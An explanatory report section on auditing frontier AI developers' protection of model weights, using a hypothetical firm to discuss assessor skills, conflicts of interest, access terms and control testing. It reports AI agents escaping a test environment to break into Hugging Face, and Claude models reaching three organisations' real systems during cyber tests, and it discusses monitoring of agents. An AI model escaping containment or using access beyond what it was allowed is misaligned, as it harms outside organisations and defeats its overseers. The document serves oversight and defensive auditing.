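These ratings are the researchers' judgments about regimes that do not exist yet, so the order of the rows is more informative than any single rating. Mitch and colleagues do not recommend a single model, because they think the choice depends mainly on how much harm frontier AI could do and whether market incentives are enough to prevent it. Only someone who expects catastrophic harm has reason to accept the cost of the strictest model.

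The laws of 2026 only partly match the models in the table. Illinois's law is as binding as the strictest model, but it lacks two of that model's main parts: a common security standard and inspectors who answer to a regulator. The Accord is closest to self-regulation. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers report to a regulator, but they describe their security themselves.

### The skills an assessor needs

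Few people could check all five of Larkfield's claims alone. The work needs at least five kinds of expertise.

| Expertise | What it contributes at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Cloud systems | Finding every storage account that Larkfield rents, including one that a research team opened without telling anybody; working out whether one employee could control two approving accounts |
| Hardware | Checking whether the device that limits outgoing data can be reprogrammed from a distance, and whether any machine has a second connection that avoids it |
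| Insider threat | Judging whether employees read a request before they approve it, and whom a criminal group would try to bribe |
| Physical security | Establishing who can reach the machines in a rented data centre, the landlord's staff included, and what happens to retired drives |
| Machine learning | Knowing how far a thief can shrink the weights and still have a working model, and what a disguised copy would look like |

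An assessor's lack of expertise in one of these areas can reverse the result. An assessor with no background in machine learning might assume that a thief has to remove all 1,000 GB of Larkfield's weights, and so accept a 24-hour response to alarms. A machine learning engineer would know that a compressed copy of 250 GB still runs, and that a thief would have time to remove it before anyone responded.

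Insider threat is the easiest of the five to neglect because the evidence can look perfect. All 600 openings in Larkfield's log may show two different names even if the second employee approves every request within three seconds. A specialist would compare the request and approval times and talk to the people involved.

A consortium can bring these skills together, with one firm leading and signing the conclusion while specialist firms or individuals examine the parts they know. All three state laws that deal with assessors allow this. The Illinois law calls for experience in "employing or contracting with" people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, SB 813 refers to employing or otherwise engaging people with enough expertise, and AB 1405 requires the members of a team to have the necessary skills collectively. None of them lists hardware or physical security, although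 AB 1405 requires whatever specialised expertise the subject of the audit demands.

If the lead firm assigns one control to each specialist, the hardware expert may confirm that the data limiter works and the cloud expert may confirm that the login rules work, while nobody checks a maintenance port that bypasses both. It is safer to make one person responsible for each route of attack from start to finish, with the specialists as advisers. Someone also has to review all the findings together to judge whether the security measures are sufficient.

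Each additional member of the assessment team also learns information useful to a thief. A criminal group with $1 million could bribe a consultant as easily as an employee, so the assessors become a possible route to the weights. SB 813 addresses this risk by requiring the state's procedures for suspending an approved assessor to take account of lapses in the assessor's cybersecurity. Larkfield can reduce the exposure by showing each specialist only the relevant systems, but the person who judges whether the security measures are sufficient will need to know nearly everything.

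AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on competence and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. There is a reasonable case for this exception, because accountants have detailed rules on conflicts of interest and a state board that can discipline them. An accountant can be licensed without knowing how to inspect a data limiter, but the profession's standards also require competence, so an accounting firm that took on Larkfield would have to bring in people who know how.

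### Payment and other conflicts of interest

Illinois and SB 813 both allow the developer to pay its assessor but forbid making the fee depend on the result. Illinois also bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different assessor the next year if it dislikes the findings.

Suppose Larkfield pays its assessor $500,000 a year whatever the result. The assessor expects a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a favourable report and a 40% chance after a critical one. A critical report would therefore reduce its expected income by $250,000 (50% of $500,000) in the following year alone. Larkfield would have complied with the rule on fees, but the assessor would still lose money by being candid. Other developers who read the report might also choose a more lenient assessor.

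AB 1405 goes further than the other two laws in restricting ties between auditor and company other than the fee. A registered auditor may not audit a company if it has any financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not assign an employee who, within the past 12 months, worked at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft extended that ban to 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets auditors seek a job there as soon as the audit ends.

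The law also forbids auditors to evaluate their own work, a real risk in a field with few experts. SaferAI, for example, scored G42's framework after helping to write it. AB 1405 would not cover a published study of that kind, but it would bar a registered auditor from auditing a company's framework that it had materially designed.

California could still address the problem of repeat business without a new law. AB 1405 lets the state add standards of independence, and SB 813 requires it to consider whether an assessor's financial relationships affect its judgment. The state could, for example, limit how many years in a row one firm may assess the same developer. A firm would then lose less by being critical, although the developer would still choose the next firm.

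### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required many plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, reports a two-year test of a different arrangement.

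The experimenters worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, continued to pick and pay their own auditors. For the others, the experimenters made several changes at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent testers then repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

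Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. Independent testers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

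Because the plants were randomly assigned to the two groups, differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the random assignment of auditors, the central pool and the repeat measurements were introduced together. A law that adopted only the central pool might therefore achieve much less than an 80% reduction.

The same incentive largely applies to AI security, because a client that dislikes a report can hire another assessor. Other features of the experiment are harder to reproduce. The testers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a numerical limit. No instrument measures whether Larkfield's security is sufficient, and two honest experts may disagree about it. Paying assessors for accuracy would therefore be difficult, and paying them for each flaw they find would encourage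 them to report trivial ones.

Random assignment may also be harder with so few developers and assessors. In Gujarat, it drew on an established pool of auditors to serve hundreds of plants. There may be a dozen frontier developers and only a handful of teams with all five kinds of expertise, some of which already work for a competitor. A developer also has a better reason than a factory owner to object to an assessor it didn't choose, because the assessor will learn how to steal its most valuable asset.

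A modified version could still work for Larkfield by letting it exclude a team it distrusts but not choose a favourite. An industry body or regulator might keep a list of six qualified teams and let Larkfield reject two without giving a reason. It would then draw one of the remaining four at random and pay that team from a pool funded by all developers.

Repeat checks would work for the narrower claims, but the judgment about sufficiency would remain hard to check this way. If 30 of the 600 openings in Larkfield's log had only one genuine approver and the assigned team ignored all of them, a second team that examined 60 openings at random would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one. The second team would need much less time than the first, and knowing that it might come would make the first team more careful.

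### Two arrangements in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic was paying Accenture, a consulting firm that is also its business partner, for outside assessment. The fee is less troubling than the partnership, because almost any professional assessor needs to be paid. If the partnership is worth more to Accenture than the assessment, a rule that covers only the fee misses the larger incentive. The Illinois Act bars a "financial interest" without defining it, so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership would count. AB 1405 names business relationships, so the dispute would be over whether this one could reasonably be expected to impair Accenture's independence. Neither provision was in force at the time.

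A developer can make a fair case for hiring a partner. A large consulting firm has many specialists, and the developer may already have vetted some of the firm's staff and signed confidentiality agreements. In a market with few qualified teams, excluding every firm that does business with a developer could leave only assessors who lack the necessary skills. But these reasons support using the partner's specialists within a consortium more than they support letting the partner sign the conclusion. The developer could also publish the approximate value of the partnership next to the fee so that readers could judge the incentive.

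METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report covered one incident, whereas a yearly security assessment is a larger, recurring job that someone would have to fund. An investigator who works without a fee need not fear losing a paying client, but is still not fully independent, because a developer that dislikes the findings can share fewer of its records next time.

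## What access the assessor needs

If Larkfield showed its assessor only its written policies, none of the five claims could pass, because every pass condition depends on something a policy doesn't contain, such as a log, a setting or the contents of a drive. Larkfield and the assessor can work out what access each claim requires before they sign a contract. This also protects Larkfield, which then has to open only what the claims depend on.

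### Evidence for Larkfield's five claims

An assessor needs to read the live system's settings to find out how a control works now, and the logs to find out how it worked in the past. Where Larkfield built a tool itself, the assessor also needs the source code, because it determines what the tool does in cases that nobody has tried yet. The assessor also has to use some systems directly, visit the data centre to look for unrecorded cables and drives, and ask staff about undocumented habits.

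| Claim | What would settle it | What the assessor must otherwise take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No stray copies | Bills from every storage supplier, permission to search all storage and hide the dummy copies, the scanner's source code, interviews with research teams | Larkfield's own inventory is complete |
| 2. Nobody can act alone | Live settings and source code of the approval system, a list matching accounts to people, the original log of all 600 openings, interviews with approvers | The settings match the policy, and two names in the log mean two people |
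| 3. Thieves with a laptop cannot reach the weights | An ordinary employee's laptop and account, the rules that separate the networks, written permission to attack from Larkfield and the data centre's owner | The separate network really is separate |
| 4. No usable copy can leave within 180 days | Settings and software of the data limiter, a site visit to trace cables, alarm rules and past alarms, permission to set off alarms at night | No second connection avoids the limiter, and someone responds at 3 a.m. |
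| 5. A stolen drive is unreadable | Purchase and disposal records with serial numbers, a site visit to count drives, encryption settings, the location of every key | Larkfield's list of drives includes the retired ones |

Supplier bills help the assessor check the first claim because they may reveal copies that the security staff don't know about. If a research team rents storage without telling the security staff, someone still has to pay for it, so the finance department may have a record.

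For the second claim, the assessor has to know where the log came from. If Larkfield exports the 600 openings to a spreadsheet, an employee could have deleted a 601st before the assessor arrived. A second record kept by a different team makes a deletion harder to hide. If the encryption system records each time it releases a key, the assessor can compare that record with the log, and a dishonest employee would have to alter both.

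The assessor can check all five claims without holding the weights. A search for stray copies can run on Larkfield's own machines and return only the names and locations of suspicious files. The red team can read a dummy file stored beside the real weights to prove that it got through.

Developers may find some of this access much easier to grant than the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the large developers in that industry body use outside assessors, mainly to test models and their safeguards. It distinguishes *confirmation*, in which the assessor checks the developer's own tests, from *robustness* work, in which the assessor uses its own methods. The first claim involves both. Hiding 20 dummy copies confirms that Larkfield's weekly scan works where Larkfield runs it. The assessor's own search is robustness work, meant to find storage that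 the scan never covers, and it requires Larkfield to let an outsider into every account it owns or rents.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports. These differ from RAND's security levels, which describe the strength of the defences. An assessor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a developer's security is very poor.

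| Level | Duration | Typical access | Methods | What the assessor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, the company's written statements, a few internal documents | The assessor's own tests, limited attack testing, interviews with key staff | Three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
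| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests, comparing practice with policy, heavier attack testing | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | A full view of all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automatic monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
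| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently selected teams, records that reveal tampering | Hardware attestation (signed statements from chips about the software they run), unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | The company complies with agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

The levels differ most in what the assessor takes on trust. At level 1, it accepts the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, it relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving it. A level 3 audit should uncover most concealment, provided that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Level 4 is for a company that might cheat at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" because they think governments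 may one day need it to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. On those figures, the $500,000 that Larkfield supposedly pays its assessor would cover a level 1 audit, but its five claims need something closer to level 2. An assessment limited to the weights might be cheaper than one that also covered misuse and the model's behaviour, but Larkfield would probably still be short of money for the night-time alarm trials.

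Because the scheme covers all of those risks, much of the access it lists for level 1 is access to a model. METR (2026) had similar access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR query the finished model and a "railfree" version and see the models' raw reasoning. It also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Such access helps an assessor learn what a model can do, but querying a model can't show whether an employee acting alone can open its weights.

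Brundage and colleagues warn against judging the risk of weight theft from an audit of the public service alone. A company may defend that service well but store its weights insecurely, so the audit could be correct and still badly underestimate the risk.

To assess Larkfield's weight security, a level 1 assessor would read the policies, watch an engineer display some settings, and interview a few managers. It could report that it found no contradiction between the policies and the settings it saw. A level 2 assessor could test the five claims directly over several months. It could report that they passed, but it could not rule out that someone at Larkfield had gone to great lengths to hide a copy of the weights.

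Brundage and colleagues want level 1 to be the minimum across frontier AI and the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting intellectual property during audits and auditors standardised their methods.

### Why the two highest levels are not yet feasible

At levels 3 and 4, the assessor must be confident it has seen everything relevant. This is hard because a small act can have large consequences. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Larkfield's compressed copy of its weights is 250 GB and would fit on one. A search of all the storage that Larkfield owns or rents would not find a stick kept at an employee's home.

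Proposals for detecting omissions include paying whistleblowers who reveal them and *compute accounting*, which looks for undisclosed work by tracking how a company uses its computing power. Compute accounting is much better suited to finding a secret training run than a secret copy of a model's weights, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation and copying its weights takes hardly any. Paying whistleblowers may therefore be more useful for detecting theft of weights.

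Secrecy is another obstacle, because the facts that would convince an outsider are often the ones the company most needs to protect. Arms control negotiators face the same problem. One possible remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but it is still too slow for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a different technique, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. It runs tests inside a protected part of a chip so that neither side sees the other's secrets.

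The assessor would also have to notice changes quickly. An engineer could switch off Larkfield's two-person rule a minute after the assessor confirmed it was on. Regulators of large American banks and nuclear plants handle this by permanently stationing their own staff on site. A technical alternative is a *data diode*, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. It could continuously send the assessor one agreed fact, such as whether the two-person rule is on, without giving an attacker a way to send commands back in.

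Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain. Even level 3 would not satisfy someone who had a great deal at stake and believed the company would exploit any chance to deceive its auditors.

### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face break-in

Outsiders may get little time to investigate, even after a serious incident. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days on site to investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

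The three investigators had far too much material to read. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site critical of OpenAI, reports that the roughly 1,200 agents (AI models acting on their own) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators may have examined more or less than that. But if they had split that many items between them and done nothing but read for eight hours a day on all six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each item.

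The investigators instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said in their report had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

If an AI agent flags a message as incriminating, a person can open it and check, but a person can check only a sample of the messages the agent reports as containing nothing of interest. If an agent dismisses 69,000 messages, and an investigator reads 300 of those at random and finds nothing relevant, the investigator can be 95% confident that the agent wrongly dismissed fewer than about 1% of them, which could still be about 690 messages.

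Larkfield's assessor has an easier job with the approval log, since one person could read 600 entries in ten hours at a minute each. The records of outgoing network traffic would be far longer, so the assessor would probably depend on software for those as well.

A separate exercise at OpenAI came closer to assessing security controls. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site and issued them devices that never left the building.

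The two researchers found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI later told them it had patched all those affecting its deployed safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. To confirm that a flaw is gone, an assessor needs access again after the fix, which a contract that ends with the first report doesn't provide.

### The terms OpenAI announced in November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the assessment, assessors may receive saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and time with its researchers.

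All four engagements concern monitoring or alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), not theft of the weights. They are still the best available indication of how much access a leading developer will give outsiders, and a security assessor would have to negotiate over many of the same restrictions.

| Assessor | Subject | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
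| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples of the model at different stages, with records of its behaviour and of the monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests, results and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers on site who use Goodfire's own software, mainly to inform OpenAI's staff |

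Some of this may expand. OpenAI has a preliminary agreement with METR for a second assessment, which would cover monitoring. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If an employee not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold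 material merely because it is unfavourable.

Under the terms in Apollo's announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal.

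Letting the developer approve the list of interviewees can greatly affect what the assessor learns. Suppose that four of the 40 Larkfield employees who may open the weights know that colleagues approve requests without reading them, and that the assessor has time for ten interviews. If the assessor picks ten names at random, it has about a 70% chance of interviewing at least one of the four. If Larkfield picks the names, the chance could be zero. Even an honest manager might leave out all four by choosing the ten most experienced people.

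### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers thought the November terms fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing.

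thezvi welcomed the agreements as useful work with credible partners, but objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also pointed to the dismissal of Korbak and two colleagues, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whatever the merits of that decision, he thinks it could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

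OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

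A four-month stay is more than most outside evaluators have had, and the lack of an industry standard is a fair reason to start small. But it is a weaker answer to people who were quoting Altman's own standard to him. OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that METR's first assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. In October, according to Mother Jones, METR had written that an outside team would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

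Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September for employee-equivalent access, on the grounds that the most serious risks may arise inside a company long before a model's release and that many depend on procedures and controls as much as on the model. Apollo hopes to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the point about procedures and controls applies directly to security, where a control can lapse between an assessor's visits.

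For a security assessor, though, "employee-like" access is an ambiguous standard. Of Larkfield's 600 employees, 560 are not allowed to open the weights, and most have no reason to know the alarm threshold or where the keys are. With the access most employees have, the assessor could not test most of the five claims. The assessor needs to see some things that only a few security engineers can see, but does not need much of what an ordinary researcher reads every day.

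Staff Slack messages may be the best place to find out that a team copied the weights to a cheaper server, because the people involved probably discussed it there. The assessor doesn't need to read every message. It could agree with Larkfield on a list of search terms, such as the names of the weight files and the commands that suspend the approval rule, and read only the conversations that contain them. This would miss any conversation that didn't use those terms.

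When a developer refuses access, Brundage and colleagues recommend quick mediation by an independent body. If the developer has no adequate justification, they recommend an *adverse inference*, meaning that the assessor assumes the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. Financial auditors have established standards for similar situations. Larkfield can refuse to let the assessor copy the weights without affecting any claim. But if it refuses to show its supplier bills and offers no other way to find unlisted accounts, the assessor cannot pass the first claim, whatever the scan finds.

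### How access can cause a leak

Developers also have good reasons to limit access. CNA reports that AI companies worry that evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals. The Frontier Model Forum adds that some tests may be impossible to repeat exactly, because doing so would expose trade secrets or require infrastructure that the developer cannot share securely. Both concerns are self-interested, but the second should also matter to anyone who wants to keep the model weights from being stolen or leaked.

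*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, is the fullest treatment. It draws on three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts, including people from frontier developers and evaluation organisations. Google supported the project. The paper argues that poorly understood risks hurt both sides, because developers restrict access out of caution and evaluators then lack the information to do their job.

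It covers evaluations of models, and it sorts the risks of outside access into seven categories. Three of them (reconstructing a model's capabilities, manipulating the model and bypassing its safeguards) matter mainly when outsiders can query or change a model, which Larkfield's assessor has no need to do. The other four apply to Larkfield directly:

- *Model theft* could occur if the assessor's search tool can read every file that Larkfield stores. A thief who took over that one account would not need to defeat the two-person rule.
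- *Accidental exposure* could be as simple as a network diagram left on a train.
- *Credential compromise* means that someone else obtains the assessor's login.
- *Access persistence* means that the login still works months after the assessor has gone home.

Hurel and colleagues match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. The measures follow familiar computer security principles. Each person gets only the access the work requires, only for as long as they need it, and both sides plan as if an attacker had already broken in somewhere. At Larkfield, the search tool could report file names and matches without letting anyone open the files, and the assessor's accounts could expire automatically on the last day of the contract.

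Reading on site protects bulky material well but short secrets badly. If source code and network diagrams stay on Larkfield's devices in a room at Larkfield, as they did for METR and Redwood at OpenAI, the assessor has no copy to lose. But anyone can memorise the alarm threshold, "1 GB in 24 hours". Larkfield could respond by lowering the threshold to a new, undisclosed value after the assessor leaves. A thief could then copy even less without setting off the alarm, so the arithmetic behind the fourth claim would still hold, as long as staff could cope with the extra false alarms.

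If the assessor works on the developer's devices, the developer may be able to see what the assessor types. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that protect the assessor's secrets from the company as well as the company's secrets from the assessor. Larkfield's assessor has to keep its list of where it hid the 20 dummy copies off any laptop that Larkfield controls. Otherwise the weekly scan could find all 20 because Larkfield knew where they were, and the result wouldn't show whether the scan works.

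A small, vetted team limits the number of people who could leak information or take a bribe. If each member had an independent 1% chance of leaking something important, a team of twelve would have about an 11% chance of a leak and a team of four about 4%. The assessor could follow the model of the *clean team* used in company mergers, a group that may read confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. For an AI developer, the obvious rule would bar team members from advising a competitor for some time afterwards. Because few people are qualified, the developer should expect this rule to raise the fee considerably.

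Supervised queries let the assessor use records without taking them away. The assessor writes a search, watches a Larkfield engineer run it on the live system, and keeps only the answer, such as the number of file openings that a single person approved from two accounts. The engineer could run the search on an old or altered copy of the log. To detect an old copy, the assessor can ask two employees to open a harmless test file that morning, then check that the entry appears in the results. A log that someone edited afterwards would still pass that check, so the assessor also needs the encryption system's separate record of key releases.

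## Checking that the controls are in place and working

Once access is agreed, Larkfield's assessor can check whether the controls exist and work. It should start with the inventory of authorised copies of the weights, because the inventory determines where to look for everything else.

### The inventory of copies

An assessor can check Larkfield's inventory in two ways. It can go to each of the three places on the list and confirm that the copy there has the protection Larkfield describes. Or it can search all the storage that Larkfield owns or rents and check that each copy it finds is on the list. Only the search would find an unlisted copy, such as one that a research team left on a cheaper server. Without the search, every later check would miss that copy too.

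NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which introduces worked examples for security assessors, calls a control a *precursor control* if an assessor should check it early because later checks need the results. The examples date from an older edition of NIST's catalogue of controls, but NIST still lets assessors use them as models. At Larkfield, the inventory is a precursor to nearly every other control.

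The quickest way to search for copies of the weights is by *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so the search easily finds unaltered copies. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so a copy that someone has rounded to 4 bits, encrypted or split into pieces won't match. The assessor therefore also has to look for large files with no known purpose. If the log shows that an engineer opened the weights for an experiment, for example, the assessor has to trace where the engineer put them and what happened next.

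Larkfield scans its storage once a week, so it can also miss copies that exist only briefly. If a copy exists for three days, and those days fall at random, the scan has a three-in-seven chance (43%) of running while the copy is there. A continuous record of large file transfers would reveal most of the copies that the scan misses.

### Examine, interview and test

The standard American procedures for checking security controls are in SP 800-53A, the companion to the catalogue that the SL5 Task Force built on. NIST (2022) describes their purpose as verifying that controls are implemented, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired results. Ross and Pillitteri (2025), in *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapt the procedures for organisations outside government that handle sensitive federal information. (Pillitteri and Ross (2026)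 published the final version under the same title.)

The draft defines three methods. *Examining* means reviewing or analysing things such as documents and settings. *Interviewing* means discussing them with the people involved. *Testing* means running a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

The draft's worked example is two-person approval, which NIST calls dual authorization. The assessor has to determine whether the organisation has defined which actions need two people, and whether the system enforces the rule for those actions. Because the organisation writes the list itself, it can leave out important actions. If Larkfield listed only "opening the weights", it could satisfy both parts while a single engineer could still suspend the rule. Larkfield's second claim is stricter because it also names suspending the rule and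 lifting the data limit. The assessor should still ask what other actions would have the same effect, such as restoring the backup onto a new machine.

| Method | At Larkfield | What it might reveal | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Read the policy, live settings, source code, list of approvers and log of 600 openings | One employee holds two approving accounts | An approver who never reads the requests |
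| Interview | Ask approvers and night staff how they handle requests | Colleagues approve each other's requests out of habit | Anything that staff hide or have stopped noticing |
| Test | Try to open a dummy file in ways the rule forbids | The rule stops working when the approval server is down | Lapses before the test, and conditions that nobody tried |

An assessor learns more from an examination the more closely it looks. NIST's overview lists three levels of reading documents, *review*, *study* and *analyze*, which range from a high-level check for obvious omissions to a thorough analysis. A quick review would show that Larkfield's policy requires two people. An assessor might need a week with the source code to discover that the program compares only account names, so one person with two accounts can pass the check.

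Software can make some checks of security controls repeatable. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a method that scores controls from files such as configurations and build logs, then applies fixed rules to rate how feasible various attacks are. In tests on five open-source AI projects, raising the scores of a chosen set of controls to the maximum improved the overall ratings but not the worst-case risk, which depended on missing controls outside that set. An assessor who automates the reading of Larkfield's files would likewise miss risks that depend on anything the files don't cover.

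Ross and Pillitteri suggest interviewing administrators, developers and staff responsible for security or access. Many of these people built the control or are responsible for it, so Larkfield's assessor should also talk to employees who only use it. Asking "What did you do the last time nobody was free to approve?" is likely to get a more useful answer than "Do you always get a second approval?"

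NIST's guidance on dual authorization, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, recommends that organisations consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Larkfield's objective doesn't cover collusion between two employees, but rotation would also stop a bribed employee from sending every request to a colleague who approves them unread. Under the guidance, organisations should also consider the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. An outage of Larkfield's chatbot is not that kind of emergency, so if engineers say they suspend the rule during outages, the assessor has found a lapse.

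For the tests, the assessor can use a harmless dummy file under the same controls as the weights and try the following:

- An employee requests the file and nobody approves.
- An employee approves their own request from a second account.
- Someone who lost the right to approve that morning approves a request.
- An employee reuses an approval from the day before.
- An engineer shuts down the approval server while a request is waiting.
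- An administrator working alone restores the file from backup.

All six attempts should fail. The assessor also needs to make one attempt with two authorised people, which should succeed. Otherwise, a broken system that refused everybody would pass.

Passing these tests supports the design of the rule and shows that it works today. If an engineer switched it off for six hours three months ago, the tests would not reveal that, but the history of changes to the settings should. If Larkfield has not kept that history, the assessor can still record a finding. Under NIST's procedures, a requirement is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the latter can mean that the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide.

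### Anthropic's misconfigured test environments

A simple test would probably have prevented a failure that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had been measuring its Claude models' hacking skills in environments run by Irregular, the security firm whose staff helped write *AI Security Priorities*. The environments were supposed to be offline, and Anthropic told the models they were, but the machines were connected to the internet. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, mostly mistaking what they found for part of the exercise.

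Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew that the connection was open. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible, because when two companies share a control, each can assume the other has checked it. An assessor can look for this problem by asking each company separately who closed the connection and how they know it is closed.

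Anthropic discovered the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic suspended all cyber evaluations and began searching its records of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified all three. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

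This is Anthropic's own account, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) repeats it without independent confirmation. In a later post, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate over an initial eight weeks. Under the agreement, METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees are free to share confidential information with it.

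Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs during the evaluations, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly. The check beforehand would have taken little effort. An engineer inside the environment tries to contact an outside address that the company owns, and the attempt should fail. Reading the instructions to the models would have misled an assessor, because the people who wrote them held the same false belief.

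OpenAI's environment might well have passed that check. The isolation was in place but too weak to contain the models, which got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

### How many cases to check

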